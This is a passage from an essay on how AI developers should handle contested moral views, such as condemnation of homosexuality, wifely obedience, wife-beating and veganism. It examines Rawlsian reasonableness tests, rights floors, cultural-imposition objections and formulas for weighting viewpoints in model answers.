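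The objection matters for language models, which learn from much academic prose. Suppose a professor of canon law defends A with citations, and a market trader in Lagos defends it by saying "because the Bible says so". A rater could easily mark the first answer as reasonable and the second as prejudice, although the two people may treat gay people the same way. In his later essay, Rawls is closer to Nussbaum on this point. He says the religious doctrines citizens bring into public debate need not be logically correct or supported by evidence, as long as the citizens eventually add political reasons that others could share.

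Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, replies that no adequate account of respect can leave out how people form their beliefs. This view is attractive because a husband may sincerely respect his wife and still treat her like a child if he believes, against all the evidence, that women can't manage money. Al-Gharbi objects instead that Nussbaum's version breaks her own rule against relying on controversial doctrines.

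A developer can draw on both sides of the dispute. The test should ignore whether a user can defend her faith, because that has no bearing on how she treats other people. But if the argument for restricting other people rests on a factual claim, such as that gay men endanger children, that claim has to be consistent with the evidence.

### Rejection, rights and who must be convinced

The contractualist test, which compares people's complaints one by one, fits single opinions better because it applies to principles of conduct. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A wife can object to a principle that lets husbands hit wives who burn the food, because it exposes her to pain, injury and fear in her own home. A husband's only objection to forbidding this is that he would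 lose a way of making her obey, which is a far weaker complaint, so C fails the test.

A is harder to classify under Scanlon's test. A believer who finds her gay neighbours' relationship repugnant can't point to anything they have done to her, so they have not wronged her. But Scanlon limits his test to what people owe each other, and he grants that many people use "morally wrong" more broadly, including for sexual conduct that injures nobody. A believer who says the relationship offends God is using the broader sense. The test therefore cannot refute A, though it does give gay people a strong objection to a law that punishes them.

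Kazeev and Phan distrust agreements of this general kind. They warn that if AI developers let stakeholders negotiate standards, and some stakeholders hold oppressive values, the procedure may endorse the oppression. The warning applies more to real negotiations than to Scanlon, who counts the reasons people have even if they don't insist on them. For example, a wife who has accepted beatings all her life still has a reason to object to them.

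A rights floor is simpler to apply. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives husband and wife equal rights during marriage and also protects freedom of religion. It therefore excludes C. It also excludes B if B means that a husband has legal power over his wife, but she remains free to promise obedience. The declaration does not mention same-sex relations, but in 1994 the UN's Human Rights Committee found in *Toonen v. Australia* that a Tasmanian law against them violated the right to privacy in a related treaty. Such rights limit what people may do to each other, so they do not exclude A as a belief.

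These tests leave open who must find the result acceptable. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong argues that liberals owe a justification of their principles only to an idealised public of reasonable citizens, who already regard each other as free and equal. Unreasonable citizens keep the ordinary protections of citizenship, but their dissent does not count against the principles, and they have no right to use their freedoms to destroy other people's. This explains why a man who holds C cannot veto a default against wife-beating by saying that he never agreed to it. But a developer that assumed everyone who holds A is unreasonable could use the same argument to avoid justifying its defaults to about two and a half billion people.

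### Splitting a view into three parts

All these tests work better if a moral view is first separated into its parts. A view often combines a conviction about how to live, a judgement on people who live differently, and a demand for coercion. A test can give different results for "my faith forbids this" and "the state should punish this", though both count as disapproval in a survey. The table applies a broadly Rawlsian test to each part of the four cases.

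| View | Conviction about how to live | Judgement on others | Demand for coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "My faith forbids me this." Reasonable | "People who do this do wrong." Disputed | "The state should punish it." Unreasonable |
| B | "I have promised to obey my husband." Reasonable if she is free to stop | "A wife who won't obey is a bad wife." Disputed | "He may overrule her whether or not she agrees." Unreasonable |
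| C | "If I deserve it, he may hit me." Very doubtful | "She deserved the beating." Unreasonable | "The law should let him hit her." Unreasonable |
| D | "I won't eat animals." Reasonable | "People who do are doing wrong." Reasonable | "The state should ban slaughter." Open to argument |

Rawls judges the law against same-sex relations mainly by whether it infringes the civil rights of free and equal citizens. Believers' view that such relations are sinful does not decide the matter, and neither does a secular philosopher's argument that they are degrading, which he treats exactly like a religious one. An objection to same-sex marriage as such would also reflect a religious or moral doctrine, but he allows that evidence of harm to children's upbringing would be a proper political reason. An opponent of same-sex marriage could therefore meet his standard of argument and still be wrong about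 the facts.

For B, much depends on what makes a wife's obedience voluntary. Rawls accepts a traditional division of labour between husband and wife if they adopt it out of religious conviction and it neither results from nor leads to injustice. The arrangement doesn't count as voluntary if wives stay at home because employers underpay women. He also discusses the common proposal that a wife who has raised the children should receive an equal share of the husband's income during marriage and of the family's gains at divorce. A wife with such a share would have money of her own if she changed her mind. If she would lose her home and children by disobeying, her promise to obey is weak evidence of what she wants.

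Nussbaum is stricter. Because Rawls counts the family among society's basic institutions, she considers a religion unreasonable in his sense if it holds that women must be subordinate in the family and that men should make all the decisions. Coercion in marriage rarely involves the state, so a developer who checked only whether a view calls for new laws would miss most of it.

Splitting C leaves almost none of it reasonable, because C already permits one person to use force on another. The survey questions concern burnt food and refused sex, although "sometimes justified" could literally include a husband pushing away a wife who is holding a knife. The wife who accepts C for herself is the only difficult case, and her acceptance matters less the harder it is for her to leave.

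Vegans' demand for a ban on slaughter seems to show that demanding coercion can be reasonable, since the ban would protect a third party, as laws against cruelty already do. In Rawls's view, Catholics who lose a vote on abortion may keep arguing against it in terms that others could accept, but may not resist the law by force. This suggests that vegans may campaign for a ban but may not burn down abattoirs. Supporters of a law against same-sex relations may also say that it protects others, perhaps children or the public's health, but they then need evidence that it does.

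### When condemnation alone does harm

This distinction favours believers who condemn same-sex relations but leave gay people alone. It does not answer the objection that condemnation by itself marks gay people as inferior.

Nussbaum reports a parallel argument by Susan Okin about women. Rawls calls doctrines of racial hierarchy unreasonable but seems to accept the major American religions, which Okin thought were as bad for women as racist doctrines are for black people. Nussbaum first answered that beliefs about religious roles differ from beliefs about political rights. The Catholic Church does not ordain women, but Catholics can support full equality for women as citizens. By this reasoning, even the Mormons' former refusal to ordain men of African descent might count as reasonable. Okin replied that a religion that taught that women have the souls of pigs could hardly be compatible with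 respecting them as citizens, whatever its leaders said about voting rights. Nussbaum accepted the example, though she doesn't think the large American religions teach anything like it.

A believer will say that A is nothing like it either, because she condemns an act, as she condemns adultery, and thinks no less of the person. But an adulterer can go back to his wife, while a gay man who obeys A has no permitted relationship to go back to. Nussbaum adds that Black parents would hardly teach their children racist doctrines, but religious parents do teach their daughters that women rank lower. Gay children are in the daughters' position, since many of them first hear A from their own parents.

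Another test is to change whom the view is about. Most people today find "Sex between people of different races is wrong" unreasonable, even when the person saying it wants no law against it. Anyone who thinks A can be reasonable has to explain the difference. One explanation is that A usually belongs to a wider sexual ethic that also restricts the people who hold it, whereas the racial rule existed to keep one group above another. Some gay users will not be satisfied with this explanation, because the wider ethic still allows everyone else to marry.

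The objection is too strong if any condemnation makes a view unreasonable, because that test would exclude almost everyone's morality. D condemns most people for what they eat, and many humanists think that a strict religious upbringing harms children. A narrower rule would exclude only contempt. Someone who treats gay people as equals might say "This is a sin, and so are many things I do", but would not say "These people are filthy". The second statement would be no better if an atheist said it about Muslims. Even the first may do more harm when a model used by millions gives it to a frightened nineteen-year-old as its own verdict than when one of his neighbours says it.

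### Kazeev and Phan's alternative

Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI to a fixed minimum standard rather than sort views by reasonableness. The standard has one aim, competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness constrain how the model may do so, and it can always refuse if no answer satisfies all three. They argue that each part can be checked against something other than popular opinion: the model's advice against the results, its claims against reality, its statements against its own internal probabilities, and its treatment of law against how predictably and impersonally institutions apply rules.

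Under this proposal, models should adapt to legitimate value tradeoffs above the floor, such as individualism against collectivism. A disagreement counts as a legitimate tradeoff if no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct and a model could adopt either side without falling below the floor.

A seems to qualify as a legitimate value by that criterion. No measurement shows whether same-sex relations are wrong, and a model can call them wrong without stating a falsehood about the world, fabricating evidence or helping anyone pay a bribe. The accuracy constraint doesn't exclude A itself, but it does exclude the claim, often made alongside A, that homosexuality is a disease, because the World Health Organization removed it from its list of diseases in 1990.

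Kazeev and Phan are inconsistent about views on gender roles, such as B. When they defend the floor against the charge of cultural bias, they say that gender roles have no external benchmark and that developers could only aggregate people's opinions on them. For this reason they keep gender roles apart from the floor, among the substantive values they exclude. But the lack of a benchmark is also their first condition for a legitimate tradeoff. B therefore fails under one passage and passes under the other, unless something else in the floor excludes it. The rest of the floor may not exclude it, because a marriage manual that advises wives to obey could be accurate about what a church teaches, honest, lawful and useful to the couple who asked for it.

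The floor handles C better, but less securely than the paper suggests. Where wife-beating is a crime, the lawfulness constraint forbids helping with it. Where it is legal, the case against helping could rest on the injuries it causes, just as the paper cites medical evidence against hitting children. But the paper also says that the user's goal determines which outcome counts, and that choosing between contested goals is a value tradeoff. If a husband's goal is obedience, some other principle is needed to make the harm to his wife count. The floor doesn't include a right not to suffer violence, which would exclude C directly.

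Lawfulness creates a different problem where same-sex relations are a crime, because a gay man who asks how to meet a partner safely wants help with something illegal. Kazeev and Phan reply that they use "the rule of law" to mean predictable, impersonal rules, not obedience to every statute. They accept that some statutes are unjust, and they describe most lawbreaking as fraud, theft or other self-interested conduct that shifts burdens onto other people. The man is doing nothing of that kind. But even a cruel law can satisfy the benchmark if judges apply it predictably to everyone. To conclude that the statute is unjust, a developer needs some account of what the law may forbid, which accuracy, honesty and competence don't supply.

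They have a more definite answer to governments that regulate what a model says. If a law requires silence, the model should interpret the law as narrowly as possible and tell the user about the omission where that is legal. Where it isn't, the developer should publish a general description of the restrictions. If a law requires the model to assert something false, no answer can meet the floor. The model can decline to discuss the subject if the law allows silence, and otherwise the developer has to obey or leave the market. So under a ban on "promoting" homosexuality, a gay user might receive only an honest notice that the model can't help him and why.

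On cultural bias, Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of their floor comes from within some tradition, and that preferring external benchmarks is itself a choice. They argue that the floor differs from the values it excludes because its targets do not change with popular opinion. That is an advantage for facts and honesty. They also compare the floor to Rawls's primary goods, the rights and resources that people need whatever they want from life, and say it is objective about means, not ends. A and B are largely about ends, which explains why the floor offers so little guidance on them.

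### When "reasonable" comes to mean "like us"

A company that returns to testing for reasonableness has to keep its own opinions from deciding the results. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) proposes that a model approximate neutrality by presenting all reasonable viewpoints, and observes that Rawls deliberately left "reasonable" vague. Employees might, for example, write "exclude unreasonable views" in the instructions for raters who have no time to examine what each believer wants from the law. The raters would then mark whatever sounds extreme to them, and the model would learn to treat only liberal opinions as reasonable, even though nobody had decided that it should.

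David Estlund identified the underlying problem in Rawls's theory in his 1998 article *The Insularity of the Reasonable*. If a justification must be acceptable to all qualified people, someone has to say who is qualified. It isn't enough that everyone the rule qualifies accepts it, because countless other groups, such as a company's policy team or a sect, could pass the same test by declaring their own members qualified. Estlund concludes that political liberals must claim their criterion is true, rather than rest it only on the agreement of people it already favours. A developer in the same position should publish its criterion and defend it to people who fail it. Neuman likewise asks for a procedure that can distinguish legitimate pluralism from preventable harm, instead of a model that merely agrees with the average rater.

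An outsider can look for drift without seeing the training data. Suppose a researcher collects 40 contested views, of which the company's staff share 20. The model treats 18 of the shared views as reasonable but only 3 of the others. This gap alone proves little, since people who care about fair terms may well hold more views that pass a fair test. So she compares only the views that involve no coercion. If the model treats all 15 of the shared views in this group as reasonable, but only 3 of the 12 others, coercion can't explain the gap. She then checks whether contempt or false factual claims explain it. If they don't, the most likely remaining explanation is the staff's own opinions.

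An easier check is to compare how the model describes matched sentences. Someone who says "eating meat is wrong" or "gay sex is wrong" condemns what other people do without asking for a law against it. If the model calls the first a serious ethical position and the second a harmful attitude, the developer may have a good reason, such as the damage to gay people's standing. But the developer should include that reason in its published criterion, and the model should apply the same reasoning to contempt for believers. The model's quotations are also suspicious if they come from one side's mildest members and the other side's harshest, so that vegans appear only as people who avoid meat themselves and Pentecostals only as people who want prison sentences for gay sex.

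The researcher can also give the published criterion to people in Lagos and Stockholm and ask them to predict the model's verdicts. If the Swedes can predict them and the Nigerians can't, the criterion probably depends on assumptions that only the Swedes share. She should also be wary if verdicts change when opinion at the company's headquarters changes, with no new argument or evidence. Some verdicts would show that the developer has stopped applying Rawls's test. For example, its model might treat a ban on headscarves in the street as a matter for legitimate debate and a believer's private disapproval of homosexuality as unreasonable. The ban is popular with some secular people, but it restricts the religious freedom of women who harm nobody.

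## Whether the test is itself a Western imposition

A developer that publishes its criterion and checks it for drift still faces a more basic objection. A few companies, most of them American, decide which moral views count as reasonable and then offer the result to people in nearly every country. The test draws on the ideas of Rawls, Scanlon, Nussbaum, Quong and Estlund, who all taught at American universities. People in Nigeria and Indonesia had no say in it, yet almost all of them support A, one of the views it puts in doubt. A Nigerian may recall that missionaries and colonial officials also called his great-grandparents' morals backward, and wonder whether the test does the same thing in different words.

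The objection is harder to answer because Americans changed their minds so recently. Around 1990, roughly three quarters of them said in the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, that same-sex relations are always wrong. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that only 40% called these relations morally acceptable when Gallup first asked in 2001. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* shows that the share has been consistently above half only since the early 2010s. A test that excludes everyone who holds A would have excluded most American adults when many of the people who now apply it were children.

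### Moral learning or local fashion

Acceptance reached 71% in 2022, and support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71%. One explanation is that as more gay people came out, other Americans learned that they had gay colleagues and cousins, and that same-sex couples could raise children well. Some had believed that homosexuality was a mental illness, as American psychiatrists officially did until 1973. If so, Americans once agreed with Nigerians about A because they knew less, which is no more embarrassing than doctors having once bled their patients.

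The other explanation is fashion, meaning that people pick up opinions from their friends, their party and the television they watch. Gallup found that acceptance of gay couples had dropped to 62% by May 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 56% to 35% in four years, while Democrats hardly moved from 81%. If learning were the only cause, acceptance should not have fallen much unless people had discovered something new, and nothing obvious about gay couples changed in that time. Conservative leaders had begun to campaign against diversity programmes, and many of their voters seem to have followed. Some Democrats probably became more accepting by following their own leaders in the same way.

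Neither explanation settles whether A is true, since people can adopt a correct opinion for a bad reason. But the figures undermine any appeal to American opinion as the standard. A model that took its default from the American majority would have agreed with the prevailing view in Lagos in 2001 and with the prevailing view in Stockholm in 2022. The figures also count against the idea that accepting homosexuality is an ancient Western value. The factual part of what Americans learned transfers most easily to other countries, because a Nigerian can check whether gay men endanger children without adopting any American's philosophy.

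### Rawls's wider limits for other societies

Rawls answered the charge of Western bias himself in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which asks how liberal societies should treat societies that are not liberal. He argues that a principle's objectivity depends on whether other peoples could accept it as equals, without submitting to anyone, and not on where it originated. He then asks much less of other peoples than he asks of citizens within a liberal society. A society only has to be "decent", not liberal, to deserve respect as an equal.

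A decent society doesn't try to dominate its neighbours. Its laws secure basic human rights for everyone and impose duties that people can recognise as moral rather than as mere commands, and its judges sincerely and not unreasonably believe that those laws serve a common good. It must consult every group, and its officials must answer dissenters on the merits, but it need not give each citizen an equal vote. Rawls's example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims can hold the highest offices. Members of other religions practise without fear, and dissent has led to major reforms in women's rights. Rawls also requires decent societies to allow and assist emigration, partly because religious freedom there may be unequal.

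Rawls calls the doctrines behind such a society "not fully unreasonable" rather than reasonable, placing them between doctrines that grant full and equal liberty of conscience and doctrines that deny it entirely. This suggests that a developer could apply a looser test to a global product than to one it sells only in Sweden. C would still fail, because security of the person is among the rights Rawls lists. B would also have trouble as a legal rule, since he says in passing that any well-ordered society must provide the elements of equal justice for women. A would pass, perhaps too easily. The list covers life, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, personal property and treating like cases alike, but not sexual privacy, so it doesn't clearly exclude even a law that sends gay men to prison.

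Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, thinks Rawls extends toleration too far. Within a liberal society, Rawls tolerates religions that are not liberal but not challenges to liberal politics, yet he tolerates those challenges when they come from other societies. Tan's main concern is for dissenters. If women in a decent society want to question their subordinate position, but only male heads of household or religious leaders may speak for them, the hierarchy they object to controls how they can object. Tan also suspects that a hierarchical society without any visible dissent has silenced it. Tesón (1995), in *The Rawlsian Theory of International Law*, credited an earlier version of Rawls's theory with making some room for human rights and political legitimacy, but judged it too forgiving of oppressive governments.

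Rawls could reply that liberal societies which refuse to recognise decent non-liberal ones will breed resentment and slow the reforms they want. Tan answers by separating judging from intervening. One can think a government unjust, and decline to treat it as a member in good standing, without sending an army or imposing sanctions. A model that tells a user it disagrees with his government's treatment of women is judging that government without intervening.

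Tan has the stronger argument when it comes to chatbots. Rawls wants to protect the self-respect of peoples, but a chatbot's user is an individual. A gay man in Kazanistan gains no respect when a model defers to his rulers. Rawls's limits bind governments, not private citizens, both at home and abroad, so they matter more when a ministry buys a model for its schools. The developer might reasonably let that ministry use it to teach an official religion, provided pupils of other faiths can decline and nobody is punished for asking questions.

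### Who agreed to human rights

A developer who prefers a rights floor to Rawls needs to know which traditions those rights come from. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is less Western than its critics tend to suppose. Eleanor Roosevelt chaired the drafting commission, but Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among its leading members. Chang argued against references to God and nature that would tie the text to one tradition. Hansa Mehta of India got "all men" changed to "all human beings". The declaration passed in December 1948 with 48 states in favour, none against and eight abstaining. Saudi Arabia abstained partly because it objected to the articles on equal rights in marriage and the freedom to change one's religion.

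Those articles matter most for B and for religious dissenters, and many of the people they now concern had no vote. Nigeria was then a British colony, and Indonesia was still fighting the Dutch. Both later ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, which requires equality in marriage, but they did so under military-backed governments that had not asked their people. Ratification binds the two states in law, but it is weak evidence that wives or husbands in Java or Kano accept the principle.

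Governments disagreed in the 1990s over how far the declaration applied. Before the World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna in 1993, Asian states met in Bangkok and declared that human rights are universal but that the world must bear in mind "national and regional particularities". Nickel (2020), in *Human Rights*, notes that those who appealed to "Asian values" wanted less emphasis on political freedoms, and in some cases on women's rights, but did not want to abolish human rights. They also wanted Western critics to leave them alone. Singapore, Malaysia, China and Iran argued at Vienna for cultural accommodations, which Western delegates tended to see as excuses for repression.

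Official statements described rights as "culturally specific". Li (1998), in *Asian Values and the Universality of Human Rights*, replies that Asia is far too diverse to have one set of values. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar argument in 1997. He cited Ashoka, an Indian emperor of the third century BC who urged tolerance between sects, and Akbar, who protected religious freedom in Mughal India while the Inquisition was still burning heretics in Europe. Europe also had authoritarian thinkers, and Sen argued that anyone who calls liberty Western and order Asian has chosen only the examples that support that view.

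Sen's history is a good answer to a government that jails journalists in the name of Asian culture. It helps less with A and B. Akbar's tolerance concerned religion, and someone can admire it and still think a wife should obey her husband. Recent law gives some support to Sen's wider point, since Taiwan began to register same-sex marriages in 2019 and Thailand in 2025. But Taiwan's voters had rejected same-sex marriage in a 2018 referendum, and the law changed only because the constitutional court required it.

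The Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, which the Organisation of the Islamic Conference adopted in 1990, shows the limits of agreement. It gives women equal dignity with men and the right to their own property, makes the husband responsible for supporting the family, and subjects every right to Islamic law. It also guarantees safety from bodily harm, unless Islamic law prescribes a reason to breach it. Some jurists read a verse of the Quran as allowing a husband to strike a disobedient wife lightly, while many other Muslims reject that reading. So even the case against C, which looks like common ground, depends on who interprets the exception.

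### Agreement for different reasons

People can agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. The philosopher Charles Taylor based a theory of human rights on this idea in a 1999 essay. He hoped for an "unforced consensus", in which each tradition accepts the same norms of conduct and supports them with its own ideas. His examples include reform-minded Buddhists in Thailand, who defend democracy and rights by appeal to non-violence and each person's responsibility for their own enlightenment. They don't need the Western idea that individuals hold rights like property. Taylor expected equality between men and women to be a harder case, because it would change roles that many people's identities depend on.

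Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese legal scholar, tried to supply such reasons from within Islam. In *Toward an Islamic Reformation* (1990), he followed his teacher Mahmoud Mohamed Taha in distinguishing the verses of the Quran that Muslims date to Mecca from the later ones they date to Medina. The Meccan verses address all people and stress their equal dignity. The Medinan verses regulated a particular community in the seventh century, and classical jurists let them override the earlier ones where they conflict. An-Na'im proposes to reverse that order, so that modern Islamic law would rest on the Meccan message. He adds a principle of reciprocity, which he finds in all the major traditions, that people should grant others what they claim for themselves.

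The argument reaches B without relying on Rawls. But few Muslim jurists accept it, and Sudan's government hanged Taha for apostasy in 1985. A developer therefore can't cite An-Na'im as evidence of what Muslims believe, but it can cite him against anyone who says that a Muslim must give up Islam to believe in equal rights.

No government publicly opposes all human rights, according to Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996). Agreement is widest on rights against arbitrary killing, slavery and genocide, which the article calls "thin", a term from the philosopher Michael Walzer. Governments accused of violating these rights seldom admit it or defend themselves by citing their culture. Cultures differ more over the "thick" rights beyond this core, and often about which to put first rather than what they contain. Denying a violation is imperfect evidence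 of agreement, since a government that depends on foreign aid has good reason to lie. Still, a government that hides a massacre expects its own people to be appalled too. By contrast, politicians in many countries proudly defend bans on gay sex.

### Culture as an excuse and as a source

Wong (2020) applied this debate to AI in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*. Wong warns that people with bad intentions can use local culture to escape an ethical demand in two ways. They can say that their culture lacks the value behind it, as when an official claims that his people don't care about privacy. Or they can say that their culture has a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention. If a ministry asked a developer to report users who ask where gay people meet, it could offer either excuse. But Wong thinks culture is still relevant. Supporters of a human rights approach to AI have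 mostly ignored it, so they have neither a complete theory nor a reliable way to apply the rights outside the West.

Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, gives a much more radical answer in *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024). He argues that colonial rule replaced people's own ways of thinking about right and wrong, and that AI companies now repeat this when they treat Western ethics as universally correct. He thinks that even "helpful, harmless and honest" hides choices, because it doesn't specify to whom a model should be helpful or harmless. His examples include Anthropic's use of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in training its Claude models, and firms that make low-paid raters apply a company's values by threatening to withhold their pay.

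The training method may also carry a bias. Gabriel observes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a score, fits utilitarianism more easily than it fits theories based on rights. Varshney objects to the reliance on explicit instructions, because many traditions teach morality through stories, dance or ritual.

His alternative draws on Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties common to everyone, such as not harming living beings and telling the truth, from duties that depend on a person's role and situation. A soldier can believe in non-violence and still kill in battle. Varshney would build this into software roughly as follows:

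1. A developer releases a base model that others are free to modify.
2. Each community turns its own values, including those it keeps in stories and art, into training data.
3. It uses the data to train a small set of extra weights, which change the model's behaviour when added to it and cost far less than retraining the whole model.
4. Communities share these add-ons in a public library and revise them.
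5. A separate program looks at the user's situation and request, and chooses which add-ons to apply.

The scheme would give the Pentecostal teacher in Lagos a model that helps her without lecturing, because her church had asked for it rather than because a company in California had guessed that she wanted it. It is less clear what happens when a user asks whether same-sex relations are wrong and gives no context. The program in step 5 must still choose an add-on, or none, and that choice is a default. If it chose by location, the gay man in Lagos would get an answer based on his neighbours' views.

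Somebody also has to decide who speaks for a community. Varshney concedes that critics see caste oppression and patriarchal texts in the tradition he recommends, and that Hindu nationalists have used decolonial arguments against Muslims. He answers that Hindus can separate their tradition from caste and from its old rules about gender. Many have done so, but people who benefit from those rules could write an add-on too. The common duty of non-harm would restrain them only if it outranked the special duties, and the soldier's example shows that it sometimes doesn't. A husband who believes in B may say that discipline is part of his role.

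View D gains the most from this proposal. Varshney includes not harming living beings among the common duties, so a floor that starts from Hindu ethics would treat the case against slaughter as close to a basic principle. D looks eccentric in American surveys but has a much older and larger following elsewhere.

Decolonial history also counts against A in places. British officials wrote a ban on gay sex into the Indian Penal Code in 1860 and took similar laws to Nigeria and other colonies, and Christianity spread through southern Nigeria largely through missionaries. If colonial rule altered people's values, as Varshney says, then today's survey answers from Lagos partly reflect that change. Nigerian Christians' faith is still their own, just as Swedes' Christianity was theirs even though it came from the Middle East. But a politician can't defend the ban as ancestral custom while dismissing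 calls for its repeal as foreign. India's Supreme Court struck down the Indian ban for consenting adults in 2018, relying on India's own constitution.

### Dissenters whom the majority hides

People in the same country often disagree about homosexuality, though the objection has so far treated "Nigerians" and "the West" as if each had one opinion. In both India and the United States, many people condemn it and many don't. Even where almost everyone agrees, some people dissent, such as Jide Macaulay, a gay Nigerian pastor who opened a church for gay Christians in Lagos in 2006 and left the country two years later after threats. A company that adopts his neighbours' view out of respect for Nigerian culture in effect excludes him from that culture.

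The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, described how this happens in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997). People who accuse feminists of being Westernised are selective about what they call Western. They may welcome foreign machines and business methods and object only when women change. Narayan says her own feminism began at home, where she watched how her family treated her mother, rather than with Western books. Her argument also applies to outsiders, because foreigners who describe a custom as the essence of a culture help the people who want to preserve that custom.

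In her 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Susan Okin argued that special rights for minority cultures often strengthen the men who control family life, and that governments should consult women, especially younger women, before granting those rights. She suggested that some women might be better off if a patriarchal culture died out or changed. Azizah al-Hibri, an American scholar of Islamic law, replied that Okin was viewing other women's lives as an outsider and confusing Islam with local custom. Muslim women who argue for their rights from the Quran do not want to give up their religion.

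Al-Hibri's reply improves Okin's argument more than it refutes it. Both want women's own voices to count, and neither would let a government or a national average decide. Cao, writing in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that human rights should not give way to practices that damage them, and notes that people often defend the denial of women's freedom as "tradition". If a Muslim user asks about obedience, a model that serves these women well would present the arguments of Muslim reformers alongside the traditional ones. If it presented only the views of traditional jurists and secular Europeans, it would repeat the choice that al-Hibri rejects.

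Pointing to dissenters only partly answers the objection. Every society has them, including American Republicans who reject their country's majority view of A, and their existence doesn't show that they are right. A company may also be tempted to listen only to the Nigerians who agree with it. And women don't always dissent where an outsider expects them to, as the surveys on wife-beating show. But dissent does establish that a majority can't consent on behalf of the people it rules over.

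### How much of the test survives

The case against C holds up best against this objection. Most people worldwide reject every justification for wife-beating, and so do large majorities of women and men in Nigeria. The regional charters that Zhou and colleagues used, from South-East Asia, Africa and the Arab world, all protect personal security. Most people in some countries, such as Tajikistan, disagree, and some jurists would keep an exception. But a developer that refuses to help a man hit his wife is not forcing an American idea on the world.

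For other kinds of coercion, the developer can appeal to the principle behind the objection. People who complain of cultural imperialism think it wrong for the powerful to impose their morality on those who have no say. A gay man facing prison in Lagos can make the same complaint about the Nigerian state, and a wife can make it about a husband who overrules her. The objector might answer that only peoples, not individuals, have a right against imposition, but he would then have to explain why, since individuals suffer the humiliation. The developer's argument needs no premise from Rawls, and a critic of the West who rejects it has to give up part of his own case.

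This argument has not yet produced agreement, though. In 2011 South Africa proposed the first resolution in the UN's Human Rights Council to condemn violence and discrimination over sexual orientation. It passed by only 23 votes to 19, with Nigeria against. Botswana's High Court struck down a ban on gay sex in 2019, and Uganda passed a harsher one in 2023. Many Muslim-majority states joined the convention on women's rights but entered reservations to its article on equality between spouses. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a paper on global digital rules, recommends that countries first seek consensus on the main benefits and harms, but on sexuality and the family they disagree about what the harms are.

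A developer that won't help enforce A or B against unwilling people therefore has good reasons for refusing, but it can't claim that the world already shares them. It can't claim even to have such reasons against the bare judgement that same-sex relations are wrong, or that a good wife obeys, because merely holding an opinion imposes nothing on anyone and no shared norm excludes it. If the developer still calls the opinion unreasonable, it should say that this is its own moral view, which most Americans came to share about fifteen years ago and some have since abandoned.

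## Choosing a rule and applying it to the four cases

A developer who thinks that reasonableness matters most, and numbers a little, still needs a rule that its staff can apply to thousands of topics. There are six main candidates:

1. Proportion: each view gets attention in proportion to its prevalence.
2. Threshold: the model takes account of every view that more than a set share of people hold, and ignores the rest.
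3. Gate with equal voice: a reasonableness gate excludes some views, however common they are, and the model treats the others equally.
4. Gate with weights: the same gate comes first, but common views then get more attention than rare ones.
5. Review: the developer may exclude any view, but it needs stronger reasons to exclude a common one and has to publish them.
6. Rising requirements: a view must meet a stricter requirement at each higher level of accommodation.

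The proportion and threshold rules need only survey data, so outsiders can check the results and staff have little room to apply their own opinions. A gate can exclude C even though many people hold it and admit D even though few do, but someone has to decide which views pass.

### One formula for three rules

A single formula covers proportion and both gated rules. It is only an illustration, and no developer is known to use it:

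sᵢ = gᵢpᵢᵃ / (g₁p₁ᵃ + g₂p₂ᵃ + … + gₙpₙᵃ)

Here sᵢ is view i's share of attention, such as its share of the words in an answer, and pᵢ is its prevalence. The gate gᵢ is 1 if the view passes and 0 if it fails. The exponent a sets how much prevalence affects a view's share, from 0 (equal voice) to 1 (proportional attention). Under Proportion, every view passes and a is 1. The table shows the results for three views held by 60%, 30% and 10% of people.

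| | 60% view | 30% view | 10% view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusions, a = 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| No exclusions, a = 0.5 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| No exclusions, a = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Largest view excluded, a = 1 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Largest view excluded, a = 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Changing from proportional to equal attention reduces the largest view's share by 27 points, while failing the gate removes all 60. A view that fails the gate loses its whole share, so the gate matters most for common views such as A. The weighting can matter more for a rare view. The 10% view gains 23 points when a falls from 1 to 0, but would lose only 10 if it were excluded under proportional attention.

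A developer who weights views must also choose which population to count. Suppose an answer to the Lagos question covers only A and its denial. Under proportional attention, A gets 96% of the answer if the developer counts Nigerians, 5% if it counts Swedes, and about 59% if it counts adults in Pew's 25 countries and China. At a = 0.5, the Nigerian and Swedish shares are 83% and 19%. Equal voice avoids the choice because A gets half the answer whichever population the developer counts.

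Under equal voice, how much of the answer an objection gets depends on how the developer divides up the views. If half the people behind the 60% view are Christians and half are Muslims, the developer could list two religious views of 30% each. Religious objections would then get half the answer instead of a third, even though nobody had changed their mind. Under proportional attention, they would get 60% either way.

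Freedman (2026) deals with a similar problem in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, which proposes that a jury vote on a model's possible answers. Each juror is a small program trained to rank answers as one person would. Language models often write several nearly identical answers, which could split the votes of like-minded jurors. Freedman therefore prefers instant run-off voting, where adding a near-copy of an answer does not change the outcome.

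Freedman tried the method on simulated jurors, with moral priorities set by hand to suit the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Juries of 30 chose answers to questions on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. The four rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in one of three when the jury mixed the centuries. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually picked the 16th-century favourite when it counted first choices or used instant run-off, and the 20th-century favourite when it used the Borda count, which awards points for every rank, or Copeland's method, which compares answers in pairs.

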